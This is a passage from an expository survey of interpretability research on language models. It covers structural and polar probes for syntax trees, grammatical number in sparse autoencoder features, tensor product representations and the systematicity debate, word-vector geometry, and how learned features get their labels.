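The sentences in a class do share a combination of properties, which meets the first half of the borrowed term's definition. The second half, that something treats the members alike, remains a conjecture about training. The study involved no interventions, and it looked only at the extremes of each direction, several of which had no recognisable pattern. Until someone shows that BERT processes the members of such a class in the same way, "cluster" describes the finding equally well and does not imply an undiscovered rule.

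## Syntax: sentence structure in activations, and how a network's features combine

The word "syntax" covers two different claims about a neural network. The first, a content claim, is that a language model represents how the words of a sentence fit together, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. The second, a version of the structure claim, is that a network's own learned features combine by rules, much as words combine into sentences. This could be true even of a network that only does arithmetic. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other, since a model could store "keys is the subject" as one more item in an unordered list.

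### Sentence structure as distance

Dependency grammar describes a sentence as a tree in which every word except one depends on another word. Universal Dependencies, a scheme for annotating many languages in the same way, puts "old" at the top of the tree for "The keys to the cabinet are old". "Keys" depends on "old" as its subject, and "are" depends on "old" too. "Cabinet" depends on "keys", and each of the remaining small words depends on the noun that follows it. Distances in this tree are quite unlike distances in the sentence:

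| Pair of words | Words apart in the sentence | Edges apart in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| keys, old | 5 | 1 |
| keys, cabinet | 3 | 1 |
| are, old | 1 | 1 |
| keys, are | 4 | 2 |
| cabinet, old | 2 | 2 |
| cabinet, are | 1 | 3 |

In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning proposed a way to look for the tree distances in a model's activations. Their structural probe is a matrix $B$ for which

$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \approx \text{number of edges between word } i \text{ and word } j$$

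where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activations of the two words at one layer. Researchers take sentences with known trees and adjust $B$ until the average gap between the two sides is as small as possible. On a new sentence, they link the words into the tree with the smallest total distance and count how many links are correct. $B$ can discard most of each activation. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), which still uses the method, keeps only 64 numbers per word.

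Squaring the distance may look arbitrary, but it lets a tree fit exactly into ordinary space. Put "old" at the origin and give every edge a direction of its own, at right angles to the others:

$$\text{old} = (0,0,0), \quad \text{keys} = (1,0,0), \quad \text{are} = (0,1,0), \quad \text{cabinet} = (1,0,1)$$

The step from "cabinet" to "are" is $(-1, 1, -1)$. Its squared length is 3, the number of edges between them, and the other five pairs match as well. If the unsquared lengths had to match instead, no arrangement would work for the whole sentence. "Keys" has three neighbours in the tree ("the", "cabinet" and "old"), and any two of them are two edges apart with "keys" in the middle. Each neighbour would therefore have to lie directly opposite both of the others, which is impossible.

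Hewitt and Manning also had a probe for depth, which *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) describes alongside the first. The depth probe uses the squared length of a word's projected activation as its depth in the tree. In the example, the depths are 0 for "old", 1 for "keys" and "are", and 2 for "cabinet".

The structural probe worked best in the middle layers of the models that Hewitt and Manning tested, and others have since extended it to sounds and word meanings. But the distance between two words is the same in both directions. "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have trees of the same shape, so the distances alone don't show who is chasing whom.

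### Direction as the type of relation

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, added the missing information with a polar probe, which tests whether each type of dependency has its own direction in the projected space. If so, the step from "keys" to "old" should be parallel to the step from "dogs" to "barked", since both lead from a subject to its predicate, and at right angles to the step from "the" to "keys". Reversing a step flips its sign, so the sign shows which word depends on the other. They trained a single matrix so that the length of a step gives the distance in the tree and its direction gives the type of dependency.

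They trained the probe on 11,827 English sentences from the web and tested it at layer 16 of three models. In one test, they checked whether two dependencies of the same type pointed in more similar directions than two of different types, where guessing would score 50%. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74%, and the raw activations with no probe 80%. A polar probe trained on a network with random weights scored 50%, so the probe did not simply learn the task by itself, which is the weakness that control tasks were designed to expose.

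Much of the 80% score for raw activations may come from parts of speech. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that activations for nouns lie close together, as do those for verbs, so a step from a noun to a verb has a typical direction even if the model represents nothing about their relation. But subject and object relations both link a noun to a verb, and they still pointed in different directions in the probe's space.

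A stricter score counts a link only if the probe gets both words, the direction and the type right. On this score, the probe recovered 70% of links in BERT-large, 63% in Llama 2 7B and 61% in Mistral 7B. That is impressive for a single matrix, but Diego-Simón and colleagues overstate the result by describing the trees as "fully represented".

They also used 100 made-up sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". The words of the main clause had nearly the same positions in the probe's space as in "The book fascinates my teacher", even though "book" and "fascinates" are adjacent in the short sentence and eight words apart in the long one. This result fits a description based on syntax better than one based on distance in the text, which would predict different positions.

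Both probes test only for dependency trees. Some linguists instead describe the same sentences as phrases nested inside larger phrases, and a probe trained on that kind of tree might succeed too.

### How the tree becomes readable across layers

In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) asked whether a probe can recover the small phrases in a syntax tree at lower layers than the sentence's frame, at higher layers, or at the same layers. In "The concert caused a major stir", the small phrases are "the concert" and "a major stir", and the frame links "concert" and "stir" to "caused".

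They took 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and trained a structural probe for each layer, on a weighted average of that layer and all those below it. For each part of the tree they then computed an expected layer,

$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell \, \big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}{\sum_{\ell} \big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}$$

where $S(\ell)$ is the share of links that the probe gets right at layer $\ell$. Suppose the score is 40% before the first layer and 60%, 70% and 80% after the next three. The improvements are 20, 10 and 10 points, so the expected layer is $(1 \times 20 + 2 \times 10 + 3 \times 10)/40 = 1.75$.

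In both sizes of BERT, the frame had a higher expected layer than the phrases in every type of sentence. Someya and colleagues call this a bottom-up derivation. In GPT-2, phrases and frame had nearly the same expected layer. The BERT result also has a simpler explanation. The links inside a phrase are mostly between neighbouring words, while the frame's links are longer, so a model that handled near words before distant ones would produce the same order without building anything from the bottom up. Separating the two explanations would require long phrases attached to short frames.

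Someya and colleagues then examined whether the timing affects behaviour. They gave the models 1,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the verb's agreement, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base preferred the correct version in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983. In the failures, BERT-base tended to form the frame too early and BERT-large too late, so they infer that there is a best time to form it. I would treat this as a hypothesis, because it rests on only 16 failures for one model and 17 for the other, with opposite patterns, and no one changed the timing to see whether the errors would change too.

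### Changing a subject from plural to singular

Number agreement suits interventions because English marks number on both the subject and the verb, and other nouns can come between them. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced it through Pythia-70m, a small six-layer language model. They trained SAEs on the output of each attention and feedforward block, and on the model's input and output vocabularies. Their prompts came in pairs that differed only in the number of one noun, such as "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees", and ended just before the verb that had to agree with that noun.

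They could not measure the outcome by comparing only "is" with "are", because a change in those two words may concern the progressive ("are barking") rather than number. Instead they used 367 pairs of verb forms. For each pair they computed

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{singular form})}{P(\text{plural form})}$$

and combined the results into one score. The score gave less weight to verbs that the model was unlikely to produce, and it penalised interventions that changed which verb was likely instead of only changing its form.

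The intervention swapped one learned feature at a time. In the plural sentence, Solinsky and Pakhomov set the feature to the value it had in the singular sentence, and computed how far the score moved:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{score after the swap} - \text{plural score}}{\text{singular score} - \text{plural score}}$$

A strength of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model now prefers singular verbs as much as it does for the singular sentence. They also made the opposite swap and repeated the experiment on two larger models. The table gives the feature in each model's input vocabulary that was best at turning plural into singular, for sentences like "The men that the dog sees".

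| Model | Plural to singular | Singular to plural |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Almost all the number features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in the input vocabularies mark the plural. They conclude that number in these models is privative, with the singular as the default. Linguists call a property privative if it is either present or absent, with no opposite value. If number is privative, there should be no equally effective "singular" feature to remove. They found just one such feature in the vocabularies of the larger models, in Llama.

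The SAE itself might cause some of this. It has to describe each activation with few features, so if singular nouns are more common, marking only the plurals uses the fewest features, even if the network treats the two alike. The results for Llama also don't fit the idea that a plural is easier to remove than to add.

How Pythia tells the verb's position whether the subject is singular or plural depends on the words between them. In "The men that the dogs", the next verb has to agree with "dogs", which is the latest word, so the model doesn't need attention to bring the information from an earlier word. When other words intervene, attention carries it from the subject to the last position, either directly or through the word immediately after the subject. At the last position, a plural subject works mainly by suppressing a feature that otherwise selects singular verbs. In part of the indirect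 route, a plural noun weakens a feature that would otherwise make the plural verb less likely.

A grammar of English would cover all this with one rule, that a verb agrees with its subject. Pythia has shared plural markers but several routes to agreement. The markers are not purely grammatical either, since one responds mostly to people ("women", "children"), another to objects ("lamps", "trucks") and a third to religion and the arts. Each of the larger models has one dominant plural feature across the three sentence types tested, which is closer to what linguists mean by "plural".

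Interventions can also mislead, because they can force a result through a mechanism the network does not normally use. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs whenever they increased its value. But in ordinary runs on "The men that the dog sees", the feature tracked the grammatical number of "dog", so the model was not using it to choose the main verb. They therefore also required a feature to take clearly different values in singular and plural sentences without intervention.

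Agreement in Pythia also depends on how likely the verb is. The model gets likely verbs right, but after "The dogs that the cat sees" it gives the wrong form "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct form "shoot" 0.00005. A survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), similarly concludes that models reuse mechanisms for some grammatical behaviour, but that these mechanisms depend on frequency and are only partly understood. Meaning can also affect such mechanisms. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes earlier work in which interventions on syntax had stronger effects when the subjects of the two sentences involved were both animate or both inanimate.

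Some syntactic knowledge is a matter of degree. English allows both "gave the boy a ball" and "gave a ball to the boy", but verbs differ in how often they occur with each pattern. Psycholinguists call this verb bias. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, found a direction for verb bias in vectors extracted from language models. When they moved a vector along this direction, the sentence structures the model preferred shifted accordingly. This is what we would expect if the model represents how often each verb occurs with each pattern, and not only that both are allowed.

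### Why a plain sum loses who did what

These studies all concern what a model represents about sentences. How the model's own features combine is a separate question. The usual description of an activation as a sum of learned features has a problem here, because addition ignores order. If "dog" is $(1, 0)$ and "man" is $(0, 1)$, and we leave the verb aside, then "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are both $(1, 1)$.

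A transformer keeps some information about word order because it has a separate activation for each token and information about positions. But a single activation sometimes has to carry the content of a whole sentence, as the one at the final full stop often does. That activation must then somehow represent that the dog is the one that bites.

Paul Smolensky worked out a solution in the late 1980s, the tensor product representation. It gives a vector to each word, which he calls a filler, and a vector to each position in the structure, which he calls a role. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second, which gives a matrix. Let the subject role be $(1, 0)$ and the object role $(0, 1)$. Then "dog bites man" is

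$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and "man bites dog" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

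The bindings are still added together, but the sums now differ. Multiplying the matrix by the subject role gives the one who bites. The first matrix gives $(1, 0)$, which is "dog", and the second gives $(0, 1)$, which is "man". This method is exact when no role vector is a linear combination of the others, and approximate in many other cases.

An activation is a list and not a matrix, and its individual numbers rarely have an obvious meaning. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore allow a further step that stretches and rotates the result:

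$$h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the fillers and roles, $\otimes$ is the multiplication just shown, and $W$ and $b$ turn the matrix into a list. The list still encodes the structure, even if nobody can see it in the numbers.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn against Smolensky

Smolensky's proposal belongs to a dispute about whether neural networks can explain thought. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that people who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "The girl loves John". They argued that this is expected if thought uses symbols, because the same parts and rules of combination produce both thoughts. A network of associated units gives no such reason to expect that a system able to represent one can also represent the other. Designers could build the parts and rules into a network, but they argued that the symbols would then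 explain the ability and the network would only implement them.

Smolensky replied that a tensor product has parts and roles without having symbols in particular places, because each binding is spread over the whole vector. In 1990 Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected that these parts are not really present. Anyone who writes "dog bites man" also writes the word "dog", but the vector for "dog" is not present in the sum in that way, so they argued that it can't cause the system's behaviour. They added that the mathematics doesn't require a network that can represent "dog bites man" to be able to represent "man bites dog".

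McCoy and colleagues took a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and moved "clever" from the role of subject adjective to that of object adjective. The model then behaved as if it had received "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This result makes it hard to maintain, as the first objection does, that the bindings have no causal role. The other objection holds mathematically, since a network can be unsystematic, but whether trained networks are systematic is an empirical question.

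To answer that question, McCoy and colleagues tried to replace a network's representations with tensor products. They trained a second model, built on the formula above, to produce vectors as close as possible to the network's. They then put these vectors into the network and checked whether it still gave the right output. This worked for several kinds of small networks that manipulated lists. They also found tensor product structure in seven large language models, and examined one, GPT-OSS-20b, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

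The most useful test compared the tensor model with a simpler account, in which a network has one indivisible feature for "scientist as subject" and an unrelated one for "scientist as object". A plain sum of such features would distinguish all the sentences above, with no rule of combination. The researchers fitted their tensor model to sentences in which "scientist" never appeared as the subject, and it still predicted the representations of sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. Indivisible features would give no basis for such a prediction. The language model had presumably seen scientists as subjects many times in training, so the result is evidence that it encodes sentences in a regular way, but not that it can understand a new combination.

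### What roles imply for learned features

Other ways to bind words to roles exist. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey several, including one that uses a matrix for each role:

$$r = Ax + By$$

If $x$ is "dog" and $y$ is "man", swapping them gives $Ay + Bx$, which is in general a different vector. McCoy and colleagues' formula can be written the same way, because binding a filler to a fixed role and then applying $W$ is equivalent to multiplying the filler by one matrix. Wattenberg and Viégas also show how to build a tree by repeating this step. A node's vector is $M_1 c_1 + M_2 c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are its two branches, either of which may itself be a combination. A word that is the second part of the first branch is multiplied by $M_1 M_2$, and a word that is the first part of the second branch is multiplied by $M_2 M_1$. The two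 positions remain distinct because the order of multiplication matters.

If the network stores "dog" as $v$ in one role and as $Av$ in another, an SAE will probably learn two unrelated features, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. Echo features could also explain why the direction that best predicts a behaviour is sometimes not the best one for changing it. Suppose each position holds toxic content from the current word in direction $v$ and from the previous word in direction $Av$. A probe trained at the last word of a prompt might learn only $Av$, and removing $Av$ would leave $v$ untouched. Wattenberg and Viégas present this case as plausible but did not observe it.

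Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue in the opposite direction and derive SAEs from fillers and roles. In the small example above, rows stand for words and columns for roles. An SAE trained on such matrices could have four features, one for each cell: dog as subject, dog as object, man as subject and man as object. Each feature extracts whatever fills a role and compares it with a particular word. The formula shows that two of the features concern dogs, which a list of four separate features would not show.

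They tested this on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, in three language models and three sentence-embedding models. They calculated an SAE's weights from the fitted tensor formula instead of training it. On average, this SAE reproduced 96% of the variation in the activations, compared with about 98% for ordinary trained SAEs. Its features were better at detecting a particular word in a particular role, separating sentences with that combination from sentences without it 95% to 100% of the time, compared with 73% to 98% for the ordinary SAEs. The comparison somewhat favours the calculated SAE, because it started from the correct list of words and roles, whereas an ordinary SAE has to learn them.

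Zhang and McCoy derive other methods from the same formula. A linear probe for the subject becomes an operation that extracts the subject role. The formula also implies the parallel steps found in word vectors. Changing "actor" to "linguist" in the subject role replaces only one binding, so the difference is the same in every sentence. They also calculated the effect of swapping activations between two sentences, using a predicted difference instead of running the model on the second sentence, as researchers normally would. Across layers and positions, the effects of calculated and ordinary swaps had correlations above 0.999 in all three language models.

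However, their sentences all have the same three slots. The subject is always the first noun and the object always the second, so "subject" and "first noun" predict the same results. A sentence such as "in the kitchen the actor will see the chef" would distinguish the two, because its first noun is "kitchen" but its subject is "actor". Zhang and McCoy leave more variable structures, including syntax trees, to future work.

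"Syntax" is also a doubtful name for what these formulas describe. A network that reverses lists has to bind numbers to positions, and one that subtracts has to distinguish 4 − 7 from 7 − 4. Binding fillers to roles predicts how representations will behave in all these cases without borrowing from linguistics. The linguistic term would add something if the roles had properties peculiar to sentence structure, for example if a clause inside another clause had the same roles as the main one. The polar probe study's results on nested sentences are some evidence of that, but they concern relations between the activations of different words, not bindings within one activation.

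### Circuits as grammars

A more literal version of the analogy treats circuits as grammars. In formal language theory, a grammar determines which strings of symbols are acceptable. Here it can be any procedure that accepts or rejects a string, or gives it a probability of acceptance. A large grammar may consist of smaller ones, and the proposal is to describe a network's circuits as these smaller grammars.

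Small grammars can combine in two ways. With AND, a string has to satisfy all of them, as an English sentence needs both the right verb form and the right word order. With OR, satisfying one is enough, as when a model accepts text that is either English or French. If each grammar accepts a string with some probability, AND multiplies those probabilities. Suppose an agreement rule accepts "bark" after "the dogs" with probability 0.99 and "barks" with 0.01, and a rule about meaning accepts both with 0.9. The products are 0.891 and 0.009, so one strict rule is enough to exclude a word. Transformers can do this easily, since adding scores before they become probabilities has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities. Researchers have found learned features that respond to grammatical errors, which would be natural candidates for such rules.

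The distinction leads to predictions about generalization. Solinsky and Pakhomov found both a singular and a plural form in Pythia's vocabulary for 1,700 nouns and 367 verbs, which make 623,900 noun-verb combinations. A network with a general agreement rule needs to learn only the forms of these 2,067 words, and will then get "lamps hum" right even if that pair never occurred in training. A network that accepts a string if it matches the first memorised pair, OR the second, and so on, has no basis for accepting a new one. In between, a network might have a separate small grammar for each sentence type. It would then handle new words in familiar sentence types but fail on new types.

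The word "circuit" doesn't distinguish these cases, because a circuit could implement any of them. Under the formal definition, disabling a rule that combines with AND should cause one kind of error in every kind of text, while disabling one of several alternatives should cause many kinds of error in one kind of text. Pythia's agreement mechanism looks like a mixture. It uses the same plural markers in several types of sentence, but it uses one of its plural-verb features only when other words separate the verb from its subject.

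The proposal's weakness is that almost anything counts as a grammar. Modular addition does, if we accept three numbers in a row whenever the third is the modular sum of the first two. Any yes-or-no procedure on a finite set of strings can also count as either kind of combination. The same procedure can accept a string because it matches one on a list of good strings (OR), or because it differs from every one on a list of bad strings (AND). The predictions therefore depend on finding the parts in the network by experiment, because its behaviour on familiar strings is not enough to identify them.

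Knowing that a network adds the scores of its parts also doesn't show whether they combine as AND or OR. For example, one part might give every word outside English a score of −20, and another might give every word outside Russian −20. An English word and a Russian word each total −20, and a word that belongs to neither language totals −40. Only differences between scores affect the final probabilities, so the sum accepts both languages and rejects the rest, which makes it an OR, even though the network would also add scores to compute AND.

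A grammar in this sense also leaves out the trees that linguists want from a grammar. "Old men and women" is one acceptable string with two structures, depending on whether "old" also describes the women. Two grammars could accept the same strings but group the words differently, and researchers would still have to look at a network's activations to find out which grammar it follows.

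## Semantics: word meaning in activations, and what it means to say that a feature has a meaning

When researchers call part of a language model "semantic", they may be referring to the meaning of the text or to the meaning of the part itself. Words have meanings ("dog" means a kind of animal), and a model that predicts text well probably has to encode something about them. But researchers also assign meanings to a network's parts, as when they label a learned feature "rabbit" or "brain sciences". They can do this even if the network doesn't process language. For example, a network that plays chess could have a learned feature labelled "the king is in danger".

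Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as an activation, from its content, which is what the vehicle is about. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* applies this distinction to interpretability. Researchers studying word meaning start with a known content, such as the relation between "dog" and "animal", and look for its vehicle, while those labelling features have to guess the content from the vehicle, and their guesses are harder to check.

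### Word relations as geometry

In Word2Vec, the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, recount an explanation by Daniel Korchinski and colleagues, which requires only that attributes such as gender govern which words appear near each other. Suppose each attribute multiplies the chance of meeting a given neighbour. Being royal might make "crown" fifty times as likely, whatever the person's gender. Logarithms turn such products into sums:

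$$\text{king} = \text{royal} + \text{male}, \quad \text{man} = \text{common} + \text{male}, \quad \text{woman} = \text{common} + \text{female}$$

In the equation king − man + woman = royal + female, which is "queen", each term is a list of logarithms, one for every possible neighbouring word. Word2Vec's numbers are approximately a compressed form of these logarithms, so they follow the same pattern.

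Results like this encouraged the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions. Kiho Park and colleagues extended the hypothesis to categories. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges nouns in a hierarchy in which, for example, an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Park and colleagues reasoned that changing "bird" to "fish" should not change the probability of "animal". The vector for "bird" should therefore be the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it. This is approximately true in language models.

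Nava and Wyart obtained the same geometry from word counts. They found that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other more often than their frequencies would predict, and that this excess falls with the number of steps $d$ between them, roughly as

$$f(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235\, d}$$

Suppose $f$ gives the inner product of two word vectors, and the words are "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". Each word has an inner product of 1.967 with itself, 0.166 with its sibling two steps away, and 0.014 with each of the words four steps away. The variation is $1.967 + 0.166 - 2 \times 0.014 = 2.105$ along the direction that separates plants from animals, and $1.967 - 0.166 = 1.801$ along the direction that separates birds from fish. Broad divisions therefore account for more of the variation than fine ones. Nava and Wyart proved that this also holds for larger trees, and found the pattern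 in Word2Vec and in the output vocabulary of Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. Vectors built from the fitted curve alone also had refinements nearly at right angles to their parent categories.

Some of this near-orthogonality follows from building a category's vector out of its members. If "animal" is the average of "bird" and "fish", and those two vectors are equally long, then

$$\text{bird} - \text{animal} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{bird} - \text{fish}),$$

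which is exactly at right angles to $\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{bird} + \text{fish})$. The studies use a more elaborate estimate than an average, but they too start from a category's members.

Gemma's vocabulary does encode these categories, so the claim about content holds, but the geometry is not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for them. The simpler description, based on which words occur together, also predicts the order from broad to fine.

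A vocabulary has one vector for "bark", whether it means a dog's bark or a tree's, so Nava and Wyart had to leave out such ambiguous words. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes that accounts of this kind treat concepts as static objects, and cites Hu and colleagues, who instead define number concepts by relations that stay stable in context.

An experiment on colour words shows why relations matter. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes how Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty examples that paired colour names with numerical codes for the amounts of red, green and blue. All the examples came from one part of the spectrum, and the model then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. When Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole system,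 so that every name had a different code but the colours kept their distances from one another, the model scored 36%. With names and codes paired at random, it scored 13%. Memorised pairs would not have helped in the rotated version, so the model must have been using the relations between colours. The experiment tested only the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show where in the network those relations are.

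### Separating grammatical form from meaning

Sentences have a meaning as well as words, and one can ask whether a model stores it apart from their grammar. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tested this on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, using about 2,000 short English sentences. For "We must carefully observe the rules" they collected other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "We can barely see the stars". They averaged the activations of these sentences to get a syntax vector. For a meaning vector they averaged the activations of the original sentence's translations into six languages. They could then remove either one from the original sentence's activation $x$:

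$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\, s$$

If $x$ is $(3, 4)$ and $s$ is $(2, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$, which has nothing left in the direction of $s$.

Acevedo and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a sentence's sequence of parts of speech. They also searched all the paraphrases for the three closest to the sentence and counted how often these included the right one ("The rules must be followed with care"). The scores are for the best layer.

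| Removed from the activation | Parts of speech | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Meaning vector | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntax vector | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Meaning vector of a random sentence | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Syntax vector of a random pattern | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Syntax and meaning separate clearly in this table, since removing either one hurts only its own task. On another measure, which compares how sentences and their paraphrases are arranged among their neighbours, removing syntax also made paraphrases less alike, while removing meaning barely affected sentences with the same grammar. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that syntax is easier to isolate than meaning, and suggest that this fits the view that syntax is an autonomous part of language. That conclusion is rather strong, because the paraphrase search improved when they removed syntax, which points the other way.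 The two vectors together also account for at most about 40% of an activation's squared length in the middle layers.

"Syntax" and "meaning" have narrow definitions here. As Acevedo and colleagues acknowledge, sentences can share a sequence of parts of speech and still differ in structure. In "She ate soup with a spoon", the last phrase describes the eating, but in "She ate soup with a garnish", it describes the soup. The test of meaning, finding a paraphrase among 2,000 mostly unrelated sentences, may require little more than the topic, so a model that represented only "obeying rules" could find the right one. A harder test would include pairs such as "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog", which have the same topic and words.

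Other studies define form and meaning differently. In *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* (2025), form is the language a sentence is in, such as French or German. The more easily two languages could be told apart from the model's activations, the less well the activations preserved meaning between them (a rank correlation of −0.83). In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), form is grammaticality, and meaning includes knowing that a helmet, unlike a cap, can absorb shocks. One could know a lot about grammar and translation without knowing that. All three studies may be right about the contrast they test, but their results don't support a single finding about where meaning is.

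### How a learned feature gets its label

A neuron or learned feature that responds to only one thing is called "monosemantic", the opposite of "polysemantic". *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) describes polysemantic neurons that seem to respond to "chimerical combinations of features". Researchers train SAEs in the hope of replacing such neurons with monosemantic features. But what counts as one thing depends on the observer's concepts. For example, a feature that responds to dogs and wolves looks polysemantic to someone who has no concept of canines.

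Researchers usually label a feature in three steps. First, they run the model on a large amount of text and collect the passages in which the feature is most active. Next, they ask a person or another language model what these passages have in common. Then they score the answer, for instance by giving a model only the description, asking it to predict where the feature will be active in new passages, and comparing the predictions with the feature's actual activations.

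A feature's strongest activations can mislead, because a description may fit all of them even though the feature is inactive on most of the text that fits the description. Suppose a feature is active in 50 passages, 48 of them about neuroscience, and the collection contains 1,000 passages about neuroscience. The feature's specificity, the chance that the topic is present when the feature is active, is 96%. Its sensitivity, the chance that the feature is active when the topic is present, is 4.8%.

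Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) report a real case of this, involving features in Claude 3 Sonnet that researchers had labelled "brain sciences", "transit infrastructure" and "popular tourist attractions". To measure the features' sensitivity, the researchers had another Claude model rate 160,000 short passages for relevance to each topic. The features were inactive in most of the highly relevant passages. For example, the "brain sciences" feature was inactive throughout a passage about proteins that stop axons, the long fibres of nerve cells, from growing through scar tissue, and the tourism feature was inactive on a description of the temples of Angkor Wat. Another feature was active in every passage with a top rating for tourism, but it seemed to concern the history of tourist attractions.

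Other features often covered some of the missed passages. For example, one tended to be active near the word "brain", where the "brain sciences" feature often was not. The model may therefore represent a topic with a group of features. Anthropic could not explain every clear case this way, and concluded that a feature may be only "subtly related to a concept".

A larger SAE doesn't necessarily produce better labels, because a single feature for dogs may split into several for different breeds. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, responded by building the hierarchy into the SAE. Following Park's geometry, they represent a corgi as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs, and the second part can be active only if "dog" is. Trained on activations from Gemma 2 2B, their SAE reconstructed the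 activations better than an ordinary one. Its features included one for marriage, with narrower ones for divorce and engagement. Among the passages that activated these narrower features most strongly was one about a proposed "tie-up" involving the software company Oracle. We can't tell from the passages alone whether the feature concerns marriage or joining in general. The SAE's design imposes the hierarchy, so the hierarchy itself isn't a discovery, but the better reconstruction suggests that it fits the model's activations.

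### The strong feature hypothesis

Critics use the term "strong feature hypothesis" for the assumption that a network computes entirely with directions in its activation space, and that each direction represents something people can understand on its own. If this were true, researchers could hope to list every feature and read off everything a model represents. The many meaningful directions that researchers have found support a much weaker claim, that networks represent some things this way.

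An argument by Chris Olah in Anthropic's updates shows how easy it is to assume the stronger claim. A 13-million-feature SAE included features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street crossings. Olah inferred that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found, which follows only if the model has a separate feature for each thing it knows.

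Critics doubt that a complete list of a model's features would capture everything the model knows. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representation, in which some part of a system stands for a fact, from tacit representation, in which the system only behaves as the fact requires. For example, a chess program may choose one move over another after comparing thousands of possible continuations. It stores a score for each move, but no single part of it stands for the reason one move is better, because that reason is spread over the whole search. If language models know some things in this way, a list of their features would omit them.

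Some parts of a computation also don't correspond to any meaning in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a reader who saw only the texts on which the counter was high might never guess its purpose. Even a correct label may not explain how a feature becomes active. A model said to recognise Arabic because it has an Arabic feature might be checking for the alphabet or for the grammar, which are very different abilities.

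One reply is to loosen the hypothesis. Olah suggests that features may need several dimensions, so that the days of the week could form a continuous shape with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. He argues that the important properties of features are that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. This answers the complaint that single directions are too simple, but not the point about tacit knowledge. The objection matters most to anyone who wants a guarantee. Finding a feature for deception would be informative even if the strong hypothesis is false, but failing to find one would not show that a model never deceives.

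### What activates a feature and what the feature does

A label based on activating texts describes the feature's input. Its effect on the rest of the network may be different. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, separate the two by using the weights of the model and the SAE, without any texts. In simplified form, each feature has a direction $r$ for reading and a direction $w$ for writing:

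$$a = \sigma(x \cdot r + b), \qquad \text{contribution to the output} = a\, w$$

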